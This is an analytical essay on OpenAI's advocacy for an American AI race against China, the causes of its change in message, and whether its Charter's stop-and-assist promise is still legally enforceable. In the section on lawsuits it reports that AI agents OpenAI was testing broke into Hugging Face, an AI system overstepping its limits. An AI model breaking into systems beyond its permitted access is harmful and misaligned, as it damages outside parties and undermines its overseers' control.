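OpenAI described the aim as "winning diffusion", which meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American systems. It used a marketing term, total addressable market, for the whole world apart from China and its few allies. The tiers left out any country that would not commit to democratic principles but had never let chips reach China and was not its ally. OpenAI didn't explain what rules would apply to such a country.

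The government did not take this advice. At the May hearing, Cruz welcomed Trump's confirmation that he planned to rescind the rule (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

#### Copyright

In American law, the doctrine of fair use sometimes allows people to use copyrighted works without permission. OpenAI argued that training AI models qualifies, because the models learn patterns from works and do not replace them. It asked the government to defend this view in debates at home and abroad, and to consider intervening in lawsuits. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the matter, since The New York Times and others were suing it over its training data.

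Lehane's strongest claim about the race was that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He reasoned that China would train on the works anyway, so a restriction would hold back American companies without protecting authors. But a restriction would still benefit authors, because American companies would have to pay them. At the May hearing, Senator Brian Schatz worried that if nobody paid people for their knowledge, AI models would eventually run short of new material. Lehane also did not consider how far American companies could make up for lost data by buying licences, or through their advantages in chips and research.

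#### Infrastructure and government use

Most of OpenAI's other requests were meant to get infrastructure built faster. New transmission lines can take ten years or more, so it proposed a law to expand the electricity network on the scale of the 1956 act that created the interstate highways. It wanted special zones with faster permits and possibly a national security waiver from environmental reviews. It also suggested that the government guarantee purchases of computing power, offer tax credits and loans, and use emergency production powers to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers.

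OpenAI called the federal government's use of AI "unacceptably low". Government security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, so OpenAI suggested a faster process and temporary waivers. It also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as analysing satellite images or classified nuclear work. These changes would have made the government a larger customer of companies like OpenAI.

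The submission's safety measures were voluntary testing, technical standards for national security risks, and better protection against the theft of models. Lehane did not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He also did not mention that developers might cut safety work to win, which was the reason the Charter gave for concern about a race. He wrote that people's freedom to use AGI needed protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

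### Altman's testimony and OpenAI for Countries

On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Trump was president. He wrote that the future could be almost unimaginably bright, but only if an American-led AI based on democratic values prevailed over an authoritarian one. He also wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe. He asked for more infrastructure but made no request about regulation.

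Altman discussed regulation when the senators asked about it. Cruz asked what would happen if the United States followed Europe and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong's summary, that Altman rejected proposals for developers to vet their systems before release, is a little too broad. Cruz had asked about approval by the government, and Altman told another senator that testing by outside experts was a critical part of OpenAI's process.

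When Senator Cynthia Lummis asked about a patchwork of state laws, Altman said it would be "quite bad". He said he could not imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules and that he preferred a single, light federal framework. He also said he didn't think slowing down was in anyone's interest at that moment.

When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, though he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on how risky a use of AI is. He thought technical standards from the federal standards agency could help but were not necessary. Lima-Strong noted the change since 2023, when Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation at another Senate hearing.

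In his written statement, Altman also described OpenAI for Countries, a new programme through which OpenAI would help foreign governments build data centres and support local AI start-ups. In exchange, the governments would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion American infrastructure project that OpenAI had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. The programme put into practice the "commercial diplomacy" that Altman had asked the US government for in 2024, but with OpenAI making the deals itself.

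Altman told the senators he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to applications such as ChatGPT. He said American companies would then learn from their users and improve their products in ways competitors could not easily copy. He admitted he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning the argument suited his own business, but said he believed it.

In June 2025, OpenAI published a short report on Zhipu AI, a Beijing company competing for the same customers. Zhipu was offering to help governments outside China build their own AI systems. OpenAI warned that Zhipu wanted to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European companies could. The warning was about who would supply the world with AI. A country could win that contest without being the first to build AGI, or build AGI first and still lose it.

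### The electricity gap

By the autumn, OpenAI's main concern was electricity. On 27 October, Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. One gigawatt can power a small American city. Lehane called the difference the "electron gap" and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what the United States had added in 2024.

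China did add much more capacity than the United States, but the figures need some care. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the month before, said that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in electricity and the United States for 12%. If OpenAI was using the same capacity figures, the 12% must be a mistake, because the 51 gigawatts added by the United States would be less than 11% of the total even if no country besides these two had added anything. However, 51 gigawatts is 12% of the 429 that China added. Capacity is also only the most that a plant can produce, and a gigawatt of solar panels supplies much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power. China's new plants serve its whole economy, so the comparison does not show how much power either country has for AI.

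Lehane proposed tax credits for factories that make grid equipment and AI servers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, faster permits, and training for electricians. OpenAI expected to need about a fifth of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades to carry out its building plans over five years.

The letter also again proposed that companies working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, receive liability protection and preemption of state rules on the safety of advanced models. States could still set their own policies on matters such as child safety and education.

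Some of the other changes would have made safety work easier. Lehane wanted CAISI to have enough staff and technical expertise to test advanced models and to report on its work each year. He also pointed out that export rules can delay safety tests involving chemical or biological weapons, because sharing the information with foreign staff may require a licence. He asked for a general permission to do such tests with vetted people, which would loosen the rules but could plausibly make AI safer.

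### Leading, moving faster and loosening the rules

OpenAI argued for American leadership in AI and faster building of AI infrastructure throughout this period. Altman's op-ed did not ask for lighter safety rules, but a month later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the state senator who introduced California's SB 1047 to oppose the bill. From January 2025, OpenAI's policy proposals asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws.

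| Document | Policies to protect or extend the lead | Policies to move faster | Lighter safety rules | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed, July 2024 | Security against theft; clearer export controls; a US-led coalition | More data centres and power plants | None requested | International norms and institutions; dialogue with China |
| Economic Blueprint, January 2025 | Exports to allies, limits for adversaries | Public money and faster permits | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary programme | Voluntary tests; shared standards with allies; child protection; labels on AI-generated media |
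| Submission, March 2025 | Three export tiers; bans on Huawei chips | Faster permits and government purchasing | Preemption and liability protection | Voluntary tests; standards for national security risks; protection of model weights |
| Testimony, May 2025 | Worldwide use of American technology | More energy, chips and data centres | In answers to senators: no prior approval, one light federal framework | Support for outside testing and rules based on risk |
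| Letter, October 2025 | Closing the electricity gap with China | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year | Preemption and liability protection | A stronger CAISI; permission for sensitive safety tests |

Each claim needs its own defence. Export controls and protection against theft can preserve an American lead by holding China back, without speeding up American developers. Faster permits for power plants would help the United States build more computing power under any AI safety rules, including strict ones.

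OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork supports uniform rules across the states, but those rules could be strict. Congress could replace 50 sets of state rules with one law requiring every developer of advanced models to pass independent safety tests. That would solve the problem Altman described to Lummis and might well be stricter than anything the states had passed.

The case for lighter rules therefore depends on how long safety rules would delay new models, compared with the size of the American lead. Altman told the Senate that the lead was hard to measure but was "not a huge amount of time". Lummis put it at about six months. Delaying each new model by two weeks would use up little of a six-month lead, while a five-month delay would use up most of it. OpenAI gave figures for the delays in building transmission lines and approving government software. In its written proposals, it counted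 state bills but did not estimate how much delay state safety rules would cause.

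## Why did OpenAI's message change?

OpenAI did not explain in its 2024 and 2025 proposals why it had gone from worrying about a race to urging the United States to win one. Any explanation has to rely on the timing, what OpenAI asked for, and accounts from people who worked there. No single explanation fits all the dates. OpenAI's need for computing power best explains what it requested, and the change of administration explains how those requests shifted between July 2024 and March 2025. But OpenAI's leaders may have been using China as an argument since 2017, in which case part of the change is that they started doing so in public.

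### A narrower Chinese gap

If Chinese progress changed OpenAI's mind, Chinese models should have gained ground before Altman's op-ed of July 2024, or at least before the tougher proposals of early 2025. They did gain a lot in 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) compares the best American and Chinese models on four standard tests. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. Some of this was bound to happen as the leading models approached full marks. On MMMU, which combines text and images, the lead fell less, from 13.5 points to 8.1.

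Later estimates of the gap depend heavily on the method. Arena is a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer, and their choices give each model a rating like a chess player's. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025, and the best Chinese model was 39 points behind in March 2026. If the ratings work as they do in chess, people would choose the American model about 51% of the time with the smaller gap and 56% with the larger one. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had effectively closed.

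Chinese models are further behind on harder tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, with data up to December 2025. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

CAISI (2026) got a similar answer for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It assumed that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and estimated both values from test results. It found that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI also used unpublished tests, which developers can't easily train for. On one that involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mathematics competition, they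 scored 97% and 100%.

Stronger Chinese models followed that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated a June release from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July. But K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training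 a model on a stronger model's outputs.

| When | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13.5 to 31.6 percentage points on four tests | Stanford HAI |
| End of 2024 | 0.3 to 8.1 percentage points on the same tests | Stanford HAI |
| February 2025 | 5 Arena points | Stanford HAI |
| 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | 39 Arena points | Stanford HAI |
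| April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months | Ahmed |

The tests from 2023 and 2024 therefore support Lehane's claim in March 2025 that the American lead had been narrowing. The lead did not clearly keep narrowing afterwards.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and six months after the op-ed, so R1 cannot explain either document. Altman and Lehane both cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese government announced that goal in July 2017, before OpenAI published its Charter, so it does not easily explain why OpenAI's message changed later.

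Chinese progress also doesn't explain why OpenAI responded as it did. In 2018 OpenAI had treated a close race as a threat to safety, but in 2025 it treated one as a reason for lighter rules. China's progress in chatbots also doesn't show that it is racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the AGI race a misleading story, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. A Chinese company could still reach AGI without its government making that a goal, but American developers had far more private money to spend on trying. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds.

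### The cost of computing

OpenAI's need for money is the best documented possible motive. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote that more people had taken up ChatGPT than anyone predicted. Serving them and training new models requires data centres, whose size companies measure by the electricity they can draw. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's figures for computing capacity and revenue, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists its main funding rounds.

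| Year | Computing capacity | Revenue | Funding round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| 2026 | – | – | $122 billion | $852 billion |

If this need motivated the race advocacy, we would expect OpenAI to have asked for things that would make computing capacity cheaper and quicker to build, and it did so in every document from the op-ed onwards. On 5 March 2025, Friar told an investment conference that OpenAI needed to build data centres faster, with enough power and trained people (Goldman Sachs, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence*). Eight days later, Lehane asked the White House for much the same things and gave competition with China as the reason. In September,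 OpenAI (2025) argued for more electricity by pointing out that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none.

OpenAI has said that it needs computing power. The claim that it talked about China to get it is an inference, though a reasonable one. Altman came closest to admitting this when he told senators that he was promoting his own interests a little.

Money explains the timing less well, because OpenAI already knew that AGI would be expensive when it made its promise. In its published account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI dates the plans for a for-profit company to 2017, and it wrote in the Charter that it expected to need substantial resources. But the scale of funding changed later. The founding donors had committed $1 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13.8 billion by the end of 2025, according to Gioino.

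The events of 2026 also fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI's need for money was greater than ever. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's annual loss would more than double to $17 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the next round, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of this depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If financial pressure were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have argued for the race more single-mindedly than before, but it began calling for shared limits. Such limits would also bind its rivals, so they might hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone, but they would not obviously help it reach a milestone sooner.

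### Rivals at home

In early 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of everyone. Its best model had an Arena rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, a gap at which people would prefer OpenAI's answer about three times in four. By March 2026, three American companies had passed it:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was at 1,503.
- xAI, which Musk started in March 2023, was at 1,495.
- Google was at 1,494.

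OpenAI was at 1,481, only 17 points above the best Chinese model. Meta had dropped back to 1,335.

Competition like this should make a company less willing to slow down, and the timing fits this explanation. The gap between the top two models on Arena shrank from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024, the year of the op-ed. But a company worried mainly about Google and Anthropic should also have asked for policies that favoured it over them, whereas most of OpenAI's requests would have helped all American developers. Google also needs power plants, and Anthropic benefits if training on copyrighted work is fair use.

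The rivalry may instead explain why OpenAI described the race as one between countries. The government has little reason to help one American company beat another, but it has an obvious reason to help all of them beat China. That motive is entirely inferred. A simpler possibility is that Altman believed what he wrote about authoritarian governments. He had already given a similar warning in 2023.

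### A new audience in Washington

Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, and within days he signed the order on "global dominance" that Lehane later quoted. If OpenAI was adapting to the new administration, its message should have changed after the November 2024 election. Some of it did. In the March 2025 submission, OpenAI left out the op-ed's proposals for new international institutions and a dialogue with China, and asked the federal government to preempt state laws.

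Altman had also approached Trump directly. In a 25-minute phone call a few days before the inauguration, he told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during the new presidential term, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). The newspaper says Altman was preparing an announcement that would outflank Musk, who was close to Trump at the time, and put OpenAI at the centre of the administration's plans for AI.

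However, the Trump administration cannot explain why the advocacy began, because Altman published the op-ed when Joe Biden was president. Both parties already shared the goal of American leadership. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI: America needs to be more like China to beat China at AI*, notes that Trump's order echoed one of Biden's on this point and differed mainly in its aim of removing the few restrictions the industry faced. OpenAI had also started opposing state regulation under Biden, with Kwon's letter against SB 1047 in August 2024. So the new administration was probably a more receptive audience for a request OpenAI already wanted to make.

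Others in the industry made the argument about China before Altman did. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on the investor Marc Andreessen's fear of an arms race with China over AGI, and his complaint that American laboratories were about as secure as Swiss cheese. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a manifesto about a national project to build superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits the manifesto with making the idea mainstream, and notes that a commission advising Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Altman's op-ed appeared a month after the manifesto. He may have been joining a debate that was already influencing policymakers, which would explain the July 2024 timing better than either R1 or the election does.

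Brockman's political donations are weak evidence about OpenAI's own motives. He and his wife supported Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited amounts) active on AI policy. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that they did so in a personal capacity, that the company had never donated to a super PAC, and that no outside group represented its views.

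### Departures and arrivals

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI around the time its message changed. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its team on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, two months before the op-ed. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it. Brundage had co-written the 2019 paper on how AI companies could cooperate. A week after R1 came out, Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, called the race itself "a very risky gamble, with huge downside".

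The policy staff changed too. Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress in 2018, left to help found Anthropic. Lehane, a political strategist who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later at Airbnb, joined in 2024 and signed the main proposals of 2025.

Lehane's submissions fit the theory that new staff changed OpenAI's message, but the op-ed does not, because Altman wrote it himself. He had also endorsed the stop-and-assist commitment in his February 2023 essay. A change of staff could explain the op-ed only if his colleagues had been holding him back before. Brundage and Adler both left after the op-ed, so their departures cannot have caused it and may have been partly a reaction to the company's direction.

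### The reports from 2017

An investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026 reported one case of staff doing that. While Clark was still at OpenAI, a policy adviser named Page Hedley presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes Clark's description of the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit. Hedley said Altman was always more concerned about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers.

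OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", but former employees say otherwise, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*.

The same investigation bears more directly on whether OpenAI's message changed at all. It reported that, starting in 2017, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed government funding to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch". OpenAI's reply of "ridiculous" was about the bidding war story, not this one.

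The three articles all rely on The New Yorker, so they amount to one source, which describes private conversations from about nine years earlier. Altman may have been exaggerating something real. China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from the same year, but it was a published industrial strategy, not a secret project to build AGI.

If the report is accurate, it counts against explanations that begin in 2024 or 2025. In 2017, DeepSeek did not exist, OpenAI had no products that could lose customers to Google, and Lehane had not joined the company. But OpenAI already wanted money, and Altman was reportedly asking for it.

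OpenAI's leaders said something different in public. In a 2015 interview quoted in OccupySF's *Open AI’s Pitch to Trump*, Altman explained why OpenAI wanted to share AI globally. If only one party could have it, he asked, how would anyone choose between Google, the American government, the Chinese government and ISIS? By 2024, his answer was a coalition led by the United States. Clark's 2018 case for American leadership, which named no rival, falls somewhere in between.

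The claim that little changed is about half right. OpenAI supported American leadership from at least 2018, and Altman may have been warning officials about China before that. But the public case for beating China dates from 2024, and OpenAI did not use it to support a request for relief from state safety laws until January 2025.

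## Is the promise still in force?

OpenAI has not withdrawn its stop-and-assist promise. Its Charter page still contained the promise in September 2026, and an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires OpenAI to publish the Charter. It is much less clear whether anyone could make OpenAI keep the promise. The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document of OpenAI's business, and OpenAI could argue that the California agreement only requires it to publish the Charter.

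### The Charter and the new principles

On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles to guide OpenAI's work:

- **Democratization:** OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and democratic processes should help settle the key decisions about AI.
- **Empowerment:** People should have useful AI and wide freedom in how they use it, within limits that minimize harm.
- **Universal prosperity:** Everyone should have access to cheap, capable AI, which will take a huge amount of infrastructure and perhaps new economic models.
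- **Resilience:** OpenAI will work with companies, governments and others on risks that no laboratory can handle alone, such as AI that makes it easier to create a new pathogen.
- **Adaptability:** OpenAI will update its positions as it learns, and will be open about when, how and why its principles change.

The nearest equivalent to the old promise is a sentence under resilience. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the Charter's promise, this could apply while OpenAI was ahead, and the other developers would not have to be value-aligned. But it is a prediction, and it sets no threshold for when the collaboration should start. It also doesn't mention helping a rival to finish first, so two companies could solve a safety problem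 together and then go back to racing each other.

Some press coverage treated the new document as the end of the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared it with the 2018 text under a heading that said OpenAI "will no longer step aside". Desmarais was right that the new principles leave the promise out, but Altman did not announce that he was replacing the Charter, or even mention it. OpenAI still had the full commitment on its Charter page in June, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found it there again in September.

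OpenAI now seems to use the new principles day to day. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. But the Charter page still introduced the Charter as the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission, and the new set does not explain how the two fit together. If the five principles had replaced the Charter, Altman's promise to be open about such changes would have required him to say so. The more natural reading is that the Charter still stands but gets less attention.

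### What company law required before and after 2025

The promise had stronger legal backing between 2019 and 2025, when the for-profit company's operating agreement put the Charter ahead of profit. The nonprofit's board also managed the company directly, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold that board to its charitable duties. If the board had protected investors by breaking the promise, an attorney general would have had a fairly direct argument against the board.

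The restructuring put this arrangement at risk. *An Open Letter* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, listed six safeguards that OpenAI might lose. The sixth was the stop-and-assist commitment, and the letter marked its future as "unknown". The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz signed the letter. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI policy adviser, signed the campaign's 2025 letters, as did staff from the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

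In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The letter Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the fate of the promise was still unknown. It asked the attorneys general to require that the new company's certificate of incorporation include a primary duty to both the mission and the Charter. It argued that a public benefit corporation's stated purpose is "toothless" by default. Directors only have to balance that purpose against other interests, including shareholders' profits, and only significant shareholders can sue to enforce it. According to the letter, no reported case in more than a decade had involved such a suit.

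In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition against its restructuring plans by saying that it fully complied with the law and would continue to do so.

The campaign got part of what it asked for. The certificate includes the mission but not the Charter, and the directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) listed the commitment as having survived "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter", but added that it would legally bind the PBC only if OpenAI put it in the certificate, which OpenAI had not done. The campaign reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not amended the certificate since.

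### The agreements with California and Delaware

The two attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. Both agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection issued the next day.

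Under clause 4 of the memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (California Attorney General (2025)). Not For Private Gain wrote that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, a stronger verb than the clause uses. The campaign's own 2026 table of OpenAI's obligations describes the clause as a duty to publish.

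OpenAI could therefore argue that it only has to keep the Charter on its website, and that the rest of the clause merely describes the Charter. California could answer that the memorandum lists the clause among the representations the attorney general relied on. If the PBC did not intend to use the Charter's principles, that representation would be false.

California's reading fits the negotiations better. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarized the condition as the PBC "using the principles" in the Charter. Not For Private Gain also quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". A duty to keep a web page online would hardly be a key concession. A court that accepted this reading would still have to apply the Charter's vague terms.

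The memorandum may also allow OpenAI to edit the Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission or a sale of control, but the notice clause does not mention the Charter. Clause 4 refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI later posts there. Under the second reading, OpenAI could delete the promise and still comply. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include such an edit.

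However, the memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. They have also accepted that a San Francisco court will settle any dispute.

Clause 8 may matter more than clause 4 because it requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The promise appears in the Charter under "long-term safety". If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, the directors could not use shareholders' losses as a reason to refuse, but they could consider those losses if it counts as business strategy. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

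Even if clause 8 applies, directors who think only of the mission might sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if OpenAI kept competing. The Charter helps show what the mission means, because OpenAI wrote in it that helping others build safe AGI would also fulfil the mission.

### Who could enforce it

Several parties have some power over OpenAI, but none has a simple way to enforce the promise.

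| Who | What they could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Replace the PBC's directors; require safety measures or halt a release | Most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board |
| California's attorney general | Sue under the memorandum; supervise the Foundation as a charity | Clause 4 may require only publication |
| Delaware's attorney general | Sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission | Less power over the PBC than over the Foundation |
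| Large shareholders of the PBC | Sue over its public benefit purpose | They would probably lose money if they won |
| The rival that OpenAI should help | Probably nothing until it has signed an agreement with OpenAI | It is not a party to the Charter or the memorandum |

Members of the public have no obvious way to sue over the promise themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

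The Foundation is in the best position to act. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model, which would be one part of ceasing to compete. The memorandum does not expressly let the committee lend OpenAI's staff or computers to a rival, but clause 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the Foundation could use that access to help another project. However, the same clause requires any sharing of advanced research to preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, and giving the research to a competitor probably would not.

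Keeping the promise would also cost the Foundation money. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The PBC's other investors could object too. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote, so directors who voted to stop competing might lose their seats, though the Foundation would choose their replacements.

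### Evidence from the lawsuits

Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, produced some evidence about how the Foundation uses its powers. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its original mission, a much broader complaint than a breach of the stop-and-assist commitment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a federal judge refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion but offered to speed up a trial. A clause in the California memorandum leaves all other litigation unaffected, so the memorandum could not settle Musk's claims.

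Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. So the committee can slow OpenAI down, at least briefly. But postponing a product for more tests is a much smaller concession than giving up a race, and the testimony does not show how OpenAI would respond to a demand that large.

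Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the Foundation's oversight role in the agreements with the attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its whole role. But if most directors see the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, they are unlikely to order the company to help a competitor.

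California has since shown that it will take OpenAI to court. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General followed in November with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against both the Foundation and the PBC. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it did not need to rely on the memorandum.

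The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances about its safeguards that it did not live up to. The state might make a similar argument about the Charter if OpenAI continued to publish the promise after privately deciding not to keep it. California would need evidence of that decision, and OpenAI could reply that few customers choose a chatbot because of the Charter.

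### What a breach would look like

Taking down the Charter would be OpenAI's clearest breach, because clause 4 requires publication and anyone could check the website. A breach would be harder to show if OpenAI removed only the stop-and-assist commitment, because the answer would depend on which version of the Charter clause 4 protects.

The most important breach would be the hardest to prove. Suppose OpenAI's own forecasters give a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and its executives agree that the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The PBC's board then votes to keep competing because stopping would ruin a planned share sale. If the minutes recorded that reason, an attorney general could argue that OpenAI had abandoned the Charter's principles and that the directors had put shareholders' money before the mission on a safety issue.

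Without such records, OpenAI could plausibly defend itself by saying that its estimate was 45%, that the rival was careless, or that the two companies had failed to agree on terms. It could also avoid creating evidence by never estimating its rivals' chances, which would not obviously break clause 4. But the Foundation's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the mission, and an attorney general might argue that they should have asked for an estimate.

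### A year under the agreements

Critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026, a year after the agreements. On nonprofit control, it found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The memorandum required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The Foundation's other nine directors also sit on the PBC's board.

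The critics also objected to directors' personal investments. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo held shares. Directors with shares in OpenAI's suppliers could lose money if OpenAI stopped competing and bought fewer chips, even if they owned no part of OpenAI.

On safety, the critics counted four teams that OpenAI had dissolved in roughly two years, including the one that prepared for catastrophic risks. They overstated the case when they wrote that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return, but the memorandum kept the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged.

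There is little public evidence that OpenAI has prepared to keep the promise. In November 2025, the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would carry out the commitment. Ten months later, the campaign wrote that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it viewed the obligation.

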